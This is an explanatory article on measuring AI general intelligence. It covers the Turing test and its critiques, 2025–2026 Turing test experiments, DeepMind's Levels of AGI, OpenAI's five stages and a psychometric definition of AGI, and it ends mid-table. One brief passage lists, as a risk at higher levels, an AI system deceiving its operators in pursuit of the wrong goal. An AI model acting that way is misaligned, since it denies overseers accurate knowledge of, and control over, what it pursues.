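# Measuring General Intelligence by Graded Capability Scales Instead of the Turing Test

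## What the Turing test measures and what a capability scale measures instead

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950, and it became the best-known proposal for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. Some researchers took it as the goal of their field. For example, Matthew Ginsberg defined artificial intelligence in his 1993 textbook as the enterprise of building a system that can reliably pass the test.

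A graded capability scale is an ordered set of levels or numbers, each defined by what a system must be able to do. Researchers use such scales to describe how close AI systems have come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence comparable to a person's, though proposals differ in how they define "broad" and "comparable". Language models, which are trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text, now pass standard versions of the Turing test, but a pass gives little information about which tasks a model can do or how hard those tasks can be.

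### The imitation game

Turing (1950) found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced it with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's criterion is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Most later versions leave gender out and have the judge decide which of two witnesses is human.

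The Turing test is conducted by typing, so voice and appearance don't affect the result, and questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess endgame and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imagined respondent takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A mistake like this helps a machine pass for a person but doesn't show that it can add.

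Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast, though people often quote its figures as the pass mark. Turing did not specify who the judges should be or how much they should know about machines, so experimenters have had to decide for themselves.

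If a machine could hold its own in open conversation, Turing saw no reason to deny it the ability to think that we grant people. But he accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still fail the test, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this a very strong objection to the test, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did play the game well.

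### Objections and replies

The verdict of a Turing test depends on the judge. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block wrote that judges may reject an intelligent machine because its answers have a machine-like style, and may accept a mindless one. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looks for key words and returns a stock reply. If you type that your father is afraid of everybody, you get a question about what else your father brings to mind. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to let the nature of thought depend on how gullible interrogators are. Having judges rate intelligence directly doesn't help, because the definition of intelligence would then contain a judgement of intelligence.

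The rules also reward deception, because the machine has to pretend to be human while the human witness only has to be honest. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, observes that successful entrants fooled judges for short periods, partly by evading their questions. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for such programs, ended in 2020. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), no entrant ever won its grand prize, which the organisers reserved for a robust pass.

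Block's main argument against the Turing test holds even if the judge is perfect. Only a finite number of strings of sentences can be typed in an hour-long conversation, so a very large team could in principle list every string in which the machine's side makes sense, and store the list in the machine. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds the strings that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. Every answer is sensible, but Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the people who wrote the list. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

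Nobody could build this machine, because its list would be too long. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of a hundred words. Even if only one in 10^300 made sense, the list would have 10^100 entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, grants that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour without looking at its inner processing.

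The philosopher James Moor had offered another defence of the test in 1976. He treated a pass as inductive evidence that a machine thinks, much as people infer one another's minds from what they do, and dropped the claim that passing defines thinking. On this reading, someone who opened the machine and found Block's list would withdraw the verdict, but the test would still have provided strong evidence at the time. This seems the most defensible view of the test, though it makes a pass only one piece of evidence among many.

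Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that anything able to pass the test would be intelligent, but objected that the test excludes too much. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls, and where two philosophers credit a thing with flight only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test correctly rejects pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, bats and hummingbirds, which can fly. French argued that the Turing test similarly detects only human intelligence.

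French supported this with questions he called subcognitive, whose answers draw on unconscious associations from a lifetime of experience. The interrogator first asks a group of people to rate, for example, how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. She then asks both witnesses fifty to a hundred such questions and identifies the human as the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average. French thought that only something that had lived in the world as people do could pass. That now looks doubtful, because a later program with no body answered a sample of his questions using statistics from the text of about 350 million web pages, and language models learn from far more text. The seagull argument does not depend on this prediction, because a highly capable system that answers in an unhuman way still fails the test.

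French also objected that the test "admits of no degrees". Adults are more intelligent than eight-year-olds, and dogs more than sparrows, yet a dog and a sparrow would get the same result. One can reply that experiments measure the percentage of judges who were fooled, but we would need data to check whether that percentage rises with ability.

### The experiments of 2025 and after

Many earlier experiments used a simpler format in which the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports a 2023 experiment of this kind, in which judges decided that OpenAI's GPT-4 was human 6% to 50% of the time, depending on its prompt (the written instructions a model receives). They judged real people to be human 66% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time.

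Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) returned to the three-party format. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator had two text conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and up to five minutes to decide which was the human. Participants played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, which gave 1,023 games to analyze. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer replication.

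The study tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, with GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. In the basic condition, a model received instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, plus background on the game and recent news. The persona condition added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so guessing would give 50%.

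| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

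A win rate near 50% is hard to interpret, because inattentive judges who guess would produce it too. ELIZA served as a check on this, and interrogators picked it as the human well under half the time, so they could tell a weak machine from a person. In both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human significantly more than half the time. In the fifteen-minute replication, 205 people played 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since withdrawn, and interrogators again could not reliably identify the human.

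Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, a language with much less training text. Their 36 judges made 17 correct final choices and 16 wrong ones, and 3 were undecided. On a measure from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance, the result was 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.97. The sample was small and the 95% interval wide, about −0.3 to 0.36, so the judges may have had some real skill. Judges who relied on colloquial Finnish, grammar or typing errors were wrong more often than right, which supports Segersven and Henttonen's view that the outcome depends on the judges as much as on the model.

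Turing test results depend on the test's format. Human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) correctly classified about 73% of spoken dialogues. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which mixed 17 people and 19 models in group discussions, participants only sometimes mistook models for people. Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task, in which a machine had to imitate a particular person in front of that person's friends and colleagues. Interrogators chose the real person over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few to distinguish from guessing.

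The three-party results show that, with suitable instructions, a language model can keep up a text conversation of five to fifteen minutes in which ordinary judges cannot pick out the person. They do not show what experts, practised judges or several hours of questioning would reveal. None of these studies used French's procedure, with its advance poll and long list of ratings, although questions about human experiences were among the least effective that Jones and Bergen recorded.

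They are much weaker evidence about intelligence. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. They cited linguistic style most often when explaining their verdicts, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, so the test does not rank systems by what they can do. Jones and Bergen doubt that the models won by tricks alone, since a winning machine has to seem more human than half the real people it is compared with. But the results support Bergen's statement in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

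Some proposed replacements removed the deception but kept either a single pass mark or a human judge. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed Winograd schemas in 2012. These are short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, in which changing one word changes what the pronoun refers to. The target was accuracy close to a person's. The original Lovelace Test of 2001 required a program to produce something that its own designer could not explain, which critics thought impossible. In Riedl's Lovelace 2.0, a judge asks for an artefact such as a story and adds one more constraint each round until the system fails, while a referee vetoes requests that are unrealistic for an average person. The score is the round in which the system first fails, averaged over judges. This test has no pass mark, so it is already a graded scale, but it is crude because five easy constraints may be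 simpler to meet than two hard ones. Riedl leaves measuring the difficulty of constraints to future work.

### What a capability scale measures

Capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, whatever mechanism it uses. Performance is its score on a particular set of tasks. That score changes with the tasks and with the test setup, which includes the instructions, tools and software around the model. The same GPT-4.5 model won 36% of its Turing test games with one prompt and 73% with another. Bergen commented that such models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. Evaluators therefore have to infer a capability from performances and state the conditions under which it appears.

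In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) describe José Hernández-Orallo's related distinction between task-oriented evaluation, which scores a system on given tasks, and ability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure the ability underlying the scores. They note that task-oriented evaluation is far more common. In philosophy, Block similarly replaced the disposition to answer sensibly with the capacity to do so. A person who is paralysed or chooses to play dumb has the capacity without the disposition. Likewise, a model may fail a task it could do because it refuses the request or misreads its format.

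A capability scale also does not measure a system's inner process or whether it understands, so Block's list machine would score at the top of any scale of conversation. That is a defect for someone who wants to know whether the machine thinks, but it matters less for judging what the machine can be relied on to do. Part of Block's point still applies to reliability, because a system that has memorised the answers to a test resembles his machine on a small scale, and its score will not predict how well it answers new questions. Testers guard against this by using tasks that the system cannot have seen.

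Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated standard, so which of two systems is more general can depend on the standard chosen. Suppose system A scores 90% on two kinds of task out of ten and 10% on the rest, while system B scores 60% on nine kinds and 10% on the last. If the standard is 50%, B reaches it on nine kinds and A on two. At 80%, A still reaches it on two kinds, but B reaches it on none.

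Many scales compare systems with a human baseline, the results of a defined group of people on the same tasks. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of that group, and the Levels of AGI proposal uses such percentiles to set its levels. Interpreting a percentile requires knowing the group, since the same translation might be better than most adults could produce but no better than most professional translators' work. Equal percentile gaps also don't represent equal differences in ability. If skill follows a bell curve, the gap between the 50th and 60th percentiles is a quarter of a standard deviation, while the gap between the 89th and 99th is more than four times as large.

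Averages make sense on an interval scale but can mislead on an ordinal one. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so level 4 is above level 3 by an unknown amount. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Suppose one system is at level 1 in one ability and level 4 in another, while a second system is at level 3 in both. On an ordinal scale whose top level is 4, their averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second system leads. Renaming the top level "10" keeps the order the same but changes the averages to 5.5 and 3, which puts the first system ahead.

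Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A test can lack it because success requires something extra, as when a mathematics problem uses such difficult English that it also tests reading. A test can also lack it because test-takers can succeed without the ability, for example by memorising the answers. The Turing test has both faults as a measure of intelligence. Models did better when they used slang, and ELIZA won some games because interrogators thought no AI would be so rude. A graded scale does not fix these faults, since dividing a poor test into ten levels makes its results look more exact without making them more valid.

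### The success curve

Giving an ability a number requires some link between ability, difficulty and results. Psychological testing has a standard one, the logistic success curve, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get harder:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the system's ability, d is the difficulty of the task and a is the steepness of the curve. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so a system's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. This 50% is unrelated to the 50% in the three-party Turing test, which is the result expected if the judge guesses at random.

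A system with θ = 4 and a = 1 has a 73% chance of success on tasks of difficulty 3, 50% at difficulty 4 and 27% at difficulty 5. With a = 2 the drop is sharper, from 88% at difficulty 3 to 12% at difficulty 5. Performance can also change while capability stays the same. With a = 1 and its ability fixed at 4, the system would score 73% on a test made up entirely of tasks at difficulty 3 and 27% on one made up entirely of tasks at difficulty 5.

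Where the curve fits, it gives something close to an interval scale. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e^a, about 2.7 when a = 1, wherever on the scale the system starts. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. A system with θ = 4 is therefore not twice as able as one with θ = 2.

Testers have to check that the formula fits a system's results. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that guesses at random gets about 25%, so the formula needs an extra term for guessing. Jaggedness, meaning great unevenness between a system's strong and weak abilities, is a more serious problem. If a system solves many tasks of difficulty 6 and fails many of difficulty 2, no single ability value θ describes it. Testers can then fit a separate curve for each ability and report the results side by side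 as a capability profile. They also need a way to set each task's difficulty d. The easiest method is to count how many people or systems fail the task, but the result depends on which group took the test. Ability rubrics avoid this by rating what the task itself demands.

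## Levels set by human percentiles

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known scale for AGI, which defines its levels by comparing systems with people. The scale grades a system by how well it does each task and how wide a range of tasks it covers. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had helped to popularise the term AGI. They released the framework in 2023, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 and revised it in September 2025.

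### Six principles

Morris and colleagues started from nine earlier definitions and related ideas. These included the Turing test and the charter of OpenAI, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They concluded that a good definition should meet six principles:

1. Define AGI by what a system can do and not by how it does it. A system then needs neither consciousness, which nobody has an agreed way to detect, nor any resemblance to a brain.
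2. Require performance as well as generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, because they could handle so many topics, languages and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues reply that this is not enough if a model's code or mathematics is often wrong.
3. Count cognitive tasks and leave physical ones optional. AGI doesn't need a robot body, so it need not be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen. It does need metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
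4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could replace workers qualifies even if the law keeps it out of workplaces.
5. Test tasks that people value in real life, including artistic and social ones, even when they are hard to score automatically. Researchers call this ecological validity.
6. Describe stages on a path instead of a single finish line, so that each stage can have its own tests and its own list of risks.

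### The grid

In this framework, performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. The grid has a row for each level of performance and two columns for generality, narrow and general. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
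|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
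| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall. No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level they thought was closest to what most earlier authors meant by AGI. They ran no tests and described the placements as approximate.

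They also tied risks to the levels. They expected job losses to become a serious problem at Expert AGI, although such a system would make fewer plain mistakes than a weaker one. They thought the most extreme dangers, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, were most likely to appear at Exceptional AGI and above.

The thresholds leave a gap near the bottom, because a system can be far better than an unskilled person and still fall below the middle of the skilled group. Such a system presumably stays at Emerging until it reaches the 50th percentile, which makes Emerging a very wide level. There is a separate dispute over whether such a low level should be called AGI.

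### Who counts as skilled

From Competent up to Exceptional, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. In the early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd gives a practical reason for this choice. Employers rarely hire at random, so it isn't very interesting that a system can beat a randomly chosen person at specialised work.

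The choice of comparison group can change a system's rating by two levels. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 50 can program, and a system writes better programs than 20 of the 50. Among programmers it is at the 40th percentile, which is too low for Competent. Among all adults it beats those 20 and the 950 who cannot program, so it is at the 97th percentile and would count as Expert.

The general formula is

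P = (1 − s) + s × p

where s is the share of adults who have the skill, p is the system's standing among them and P is its standing among all adults, all written as fractions. It assumes that the system does better than everyone who lacks the skill. In the town, s is 0.05 and p is 0.4, so P is 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.97. When a skill is rare, P is high whatever p is. If only 1% of adults can do something, a system that merely matches the weakest of them is already at about the 99th percentile of the whole population.

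Comparing systems with skilled people prevents this inflation, but testers still have to decide who counts as skilled. Suppose ten of the town's programmers are professionals, and all ten write better programs than the system. A tester who counts only professionals as skilled would put the system at the bottom of the group. Fluency in English is a much easier standard, which most adults in an English-speaking country meet, so "Expert" means different amounts of ability on different tasks.

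Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule of comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, which is a comparison with the general population. It might rank much lower among people who draw well.

They add that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write instructions that bring out its best work. The higher rating is right if the levels should measure potential, and the lower one if tests should resemble real use. The six principles include both criteria without ranking them.

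### How many tasks are "most"

A general system's level also depends on what "most tasks" means. Each figure in this table is a hypothetical system's percentile among adults who have the skill. Even the system's weakest results match those of an unskilled person.

| Task | Percentile | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 99 | Exceptional |
| Solving set mathematics problems | 97 | Expert |
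| Writing short programs | 96 | Expert |
| Translating news articles | 94 | Expert |
| Summarising long reports | 92 | Expert |
| Drafting business letters | 91 | Expert |
| Analysing a table of data | 72 | Competent |
| Planning a week-long project | 55 | Competent |
| Learning a new game by playing it | 30 | Emerging |
| Reading crowded diagrams | 12 | Emerging |

We can rate the system by ranking its ten results from best to worst. If "most" means 60% of the tasks, the sixth result sets the level. That result is 91, so the system is an Expert AGI. If "most" means 70% or 80%, the seventh or eighth result sets the level, and the system is Competent. At 90%, the ninth result sets the level, and the system is Emerging. Changing the definition of "most" from 60% to 90% therefore lowers the rating by two levels, even though the system's abilities are the same. Its average percentile, about 74,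 does not affect the rating.

The level also depends on how the tasks are listed. Suppose testers replace "writing short programs" with eleven tasks, each for a different programming language, and the system scores above the 90th percentile on all of them. Under a 90% rule, the level now depends on the eighteenth-highest of twenty results, which is 55, so the system rises from Emerging to Competent. Testers might also make certain tasks compulsory. If every general system had to be Competent at learning new skills, the invented system would stay at Emerging even under the 60% rule.

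Morris and colleagues do not fix the list of tasks, the share of tasks required or whether any task is compulsory. They mention 90% only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set. They expect the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent despite having weak spots. They also propose no benchmark, because they think developing one is very complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines.

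"Levels of AGI" calls for a "living benchmark" with an agreed way to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might be able to do. Once a system had passed the great majority of the tasks, including new ones, any undiscovered failures would probably be too unusual to matter in practice. But ratings from different years would be based on different lists of tasks, so a fair comparison would require retesting older systems.

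Their wording is inconsistent about how strict the rule should be. They define a level by performance on "most" tasks, but they also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Taken literally, this would let a few failures rule out a rating. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also suggests a strict rule. It describes a system's level as the "floor" of its general abilities, with stronger skills rising above it. Under a 60% rule, the invented system would be an Expert AGI while doing worse than 88% of skilled people at reading diagrams, which is hard to call an Expert floor. A share of 90% or more therefore seems closer to the intended rule, although a few weak areas can then lower the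 rating of a system that is excellent elsewhere.

Another objection is that the grid's two columns, "narrow" and "general", are too coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality instead of two. The grid has no place, for example, for a system that handles all the paperwork of an insurance office and nothing else, since it does far more than a chess program but far less than a general assistant. The objection applies to the grid more than to the underlying idea, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower.

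### Ratings since 2023

In their 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept their September 2023 assessment and the same example models. The revision is therefore not evidence about the models of 2025, although Todd cites it when he writes that AI has reached Emerging but not Competent AGI.

Todd judged the models of early 2026 to be superhuman at reading and recalling information, and expert at coding tasks that take several hours and at scientific questions with known answers. But he thought them worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, visual navigation, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. This profile resembles the invented system's, so the level these models reach depends on the share of tasks required. The assessment is informal, and more capable models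 have appeared since.

Morris, who led the original work, has since published a study with Altman and colleagues comparing Google's Gemini models with people on two tasks. The study uses z-scores, the number of standard deviations a score is above or below the human average. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics exam, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20. Its z-score was (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02.

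If human scores follow a bell curve, these results are at about the 98th and 15th percentiles. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 in mathematics and 75% on the puzzles, which puts it just below the 99th percentile and at about the 68th. By the grid's thresholds, it would be an Expert in mathematics and Competent on the puzzles, where its predecessor fell well short of Competent. Morris, Altman and colleagues do not give either model an overall level, and two tasks would be far too few to determine one. The puzzle comparison also uses people in general, not people skilled at such puzzles.

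Other work from Google DeepMind in 2026 treated AGI as still to come. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, said that AGI might arrive within the next decade or less. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) described the levels as a first step and proposed comparing systems with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

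The question became a public dispute in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, gives both sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. Legg thought this was premature and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains the term as the ability to do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do.

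Neither side based its position on a scored list of tasks, so these were expert opinions about where the line lies. The shared vocabulary can also mislead, because Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses "competent" for the first of the consultancy's own four stages. Forrester's criteria are whether software can teach itself new skills, collaborate and build tools, not whether it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

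It is also unclear who should decide such disputes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of several definitions of AGI, credits the framework with making it harder to change the standard after systems meet it, because the question no longer has a yes-or-no answer. But it notes that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote the framework. The assessment does not treat this as a sign that Google DeepMind chose its ratings for strategic reasons, but the concern is practical because the laboratory also builds some of the systems the scale would rate.

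### The analogy with driving automation

Morris and colleagues compare their levels to those for self-driving vehicles, which gave engineers and policymakers a common vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, also defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over, as long as the vehicle stays within set conditions, such as one business district. At Level 5 the system can drive without those limits.

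Driving levels describe how a system is designed to divide the work with the driver, while AGI levels are claims about performance. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. The manufacturer sets the driving level, and according to SAE International the information needed to assign one "cannot be empirically derived". The level therefore doesn't show how well a car drives, and a badly made Level 4 system could crash more often than a careful driver with a Level 2 system. An AGI developer cannot make a model Competent by declaring that it was designed to be, because that level depends on how the model performs.

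Driving levels are much easier to assign than AGI levels. Engineers who disagree about a car can consult its design and the instructions to the driver, but Morris and colleagues have not yet built the benchmark that researchers need to resolve a disagreement about an AGI level. The analogy supports agreeing on names for stages, but not drawing the lines at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles.

SAE International assigns driving automation levels to features rather than whole vehicles, so the same car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 system for traffic jams. AI developers could likewise report a level for each task. Morris and colleagues recommend something similar, asking developers to publish the mix of levels a model reaches. Such a capability profile would avoid the question of what "most tasks" means.

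Morris and colleagues also propose separate autonomy levels, which describe how people and AI share a task and are a closer counterpart to driving levels. At Level 0 people work without AI. At Levels 1 to 3 AI serves first as a tool, then as a consultant that acts only when asked, then as an equal collaborator. At Level 4 it leads the work with guidance from people, and at Level 5 it acts alone. More capable systems make higher levels practical. Morris and colleagues thought that Emerging AGI would probably suffice for a consultant, while a fully autonomous agent would probably need Exceptional AGI or better. But people can always choose less autonomy than a system could handle, much as a learner driver might use a car with no automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point by describing how an equally capable model would handle one request, a question about the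 economic effects of AI, at five levels of autonomy. Autonomy is therefore a choice about how to use a system and should not count towards its capability level.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale orders systems by the kind of thing they do. The company showed it to staff on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to the news site PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages:

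1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

Quartz reports that a Reasoner matches a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools, and that an Agent can act for a user over several days. OpenAI placed itself at the first stage at the time and believed it was close to the second.

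The scale is easy to understand, and most of it requires no comparison with a sample of people. But the doctorate is the only standard of quality in the published descriptions, so it is unclear whether a system that works for several days and produces a poor result counts as an Agent. The Levels of AGI would rank that result by percentile among people who do such projects.

The order of the stages is also open to question. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins better than the best scientists, so it can help with invention, yet it can't hold a conversation. Even if OpenAI meant the stages only for general systems, a general model might suggest a useful invention before it could be trusted to work alone for several days. A percentile scale does not have this problem, because any system that reaches the 90th percentile on a task has also reached the 50th.

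AGI is not one of the five stages. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where it belonged, given that building AGI is central to OpenAI's mission. The last stage, Organizations, seems too late, because OpenAI's description of it is close to how Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI on their own scale, but this doesn't identify one of OpenAI's stages, because their scale uses human percentiles and OpenAI's uses kinds of behaviour. A tester could measure both, for instance by comparing a system's several-day projects with those of people who do such work for a living.

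## Scoring a system on a list of human mental abilities

The Levels of AGI do not specify which tasks a general system has to do. Psychologists who design intelligence tests also have to choose tasks, since a test can sample only a few of the things people do with their minds. Most major tests now follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a list of mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned this list into a test for AI systems, scored from 0% to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

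### How psychologists derived the list

CHC theory comes from correlations between test scores. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but some tests correlate much more closely than the rest. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of closely correlated tests, and they treat each group as a sign that its tests draw on the same ability.

Suppose people take tests of vocabulary (1), general knowledge (2), pattern puzzles (3) and number series (4). The correlation is 0.7 between vocabulary and general knowledge, 0.7 between puzzles and series, and 0.3 between any other two tests. If a single ability explained all the results, the correlation between tests i and j would be

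r_ij = λ_i × λ_j

where λ, the loading, is a test's correlation with that ability. Then r_12 × r_34 would equal r_13 × r_24, because both multiply the same four loadings. But the first product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so one ability is not enough.

Two abilities fit the correlations, one behind vocabulary and general knowledge and the other behind puzzles and series. Each test's loading on its ability is then the square root of 0.7, about 0.84. The two abilities must correlate at about 0.43, because 0.7 × 0.43 gives the correlation of 0.3 between tests from different pairs.

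CHC theory arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy because they correlate with one another. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems come below it, and each broad ability covers several narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of its main developers, Kevin McGrew, is among the paper's 33 authors. The theory also has critics within psychology, and the paper refers readers to them.

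Factor analysis can only detect abilities on which people differ. Almost every adult knows what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, so asking about it does little to tell people apart. A machine might still get the question wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues include it as an example of common sense.

### From ten abilities to a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. They score ten broad abilities, worth 10 percentage points each, and divide each ability into parts. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every part, a higher standard than having a college degree. The score excludes physical skills and is not meant to predict how many jobs a system could automate.

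| Ability | Parts and maximum points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
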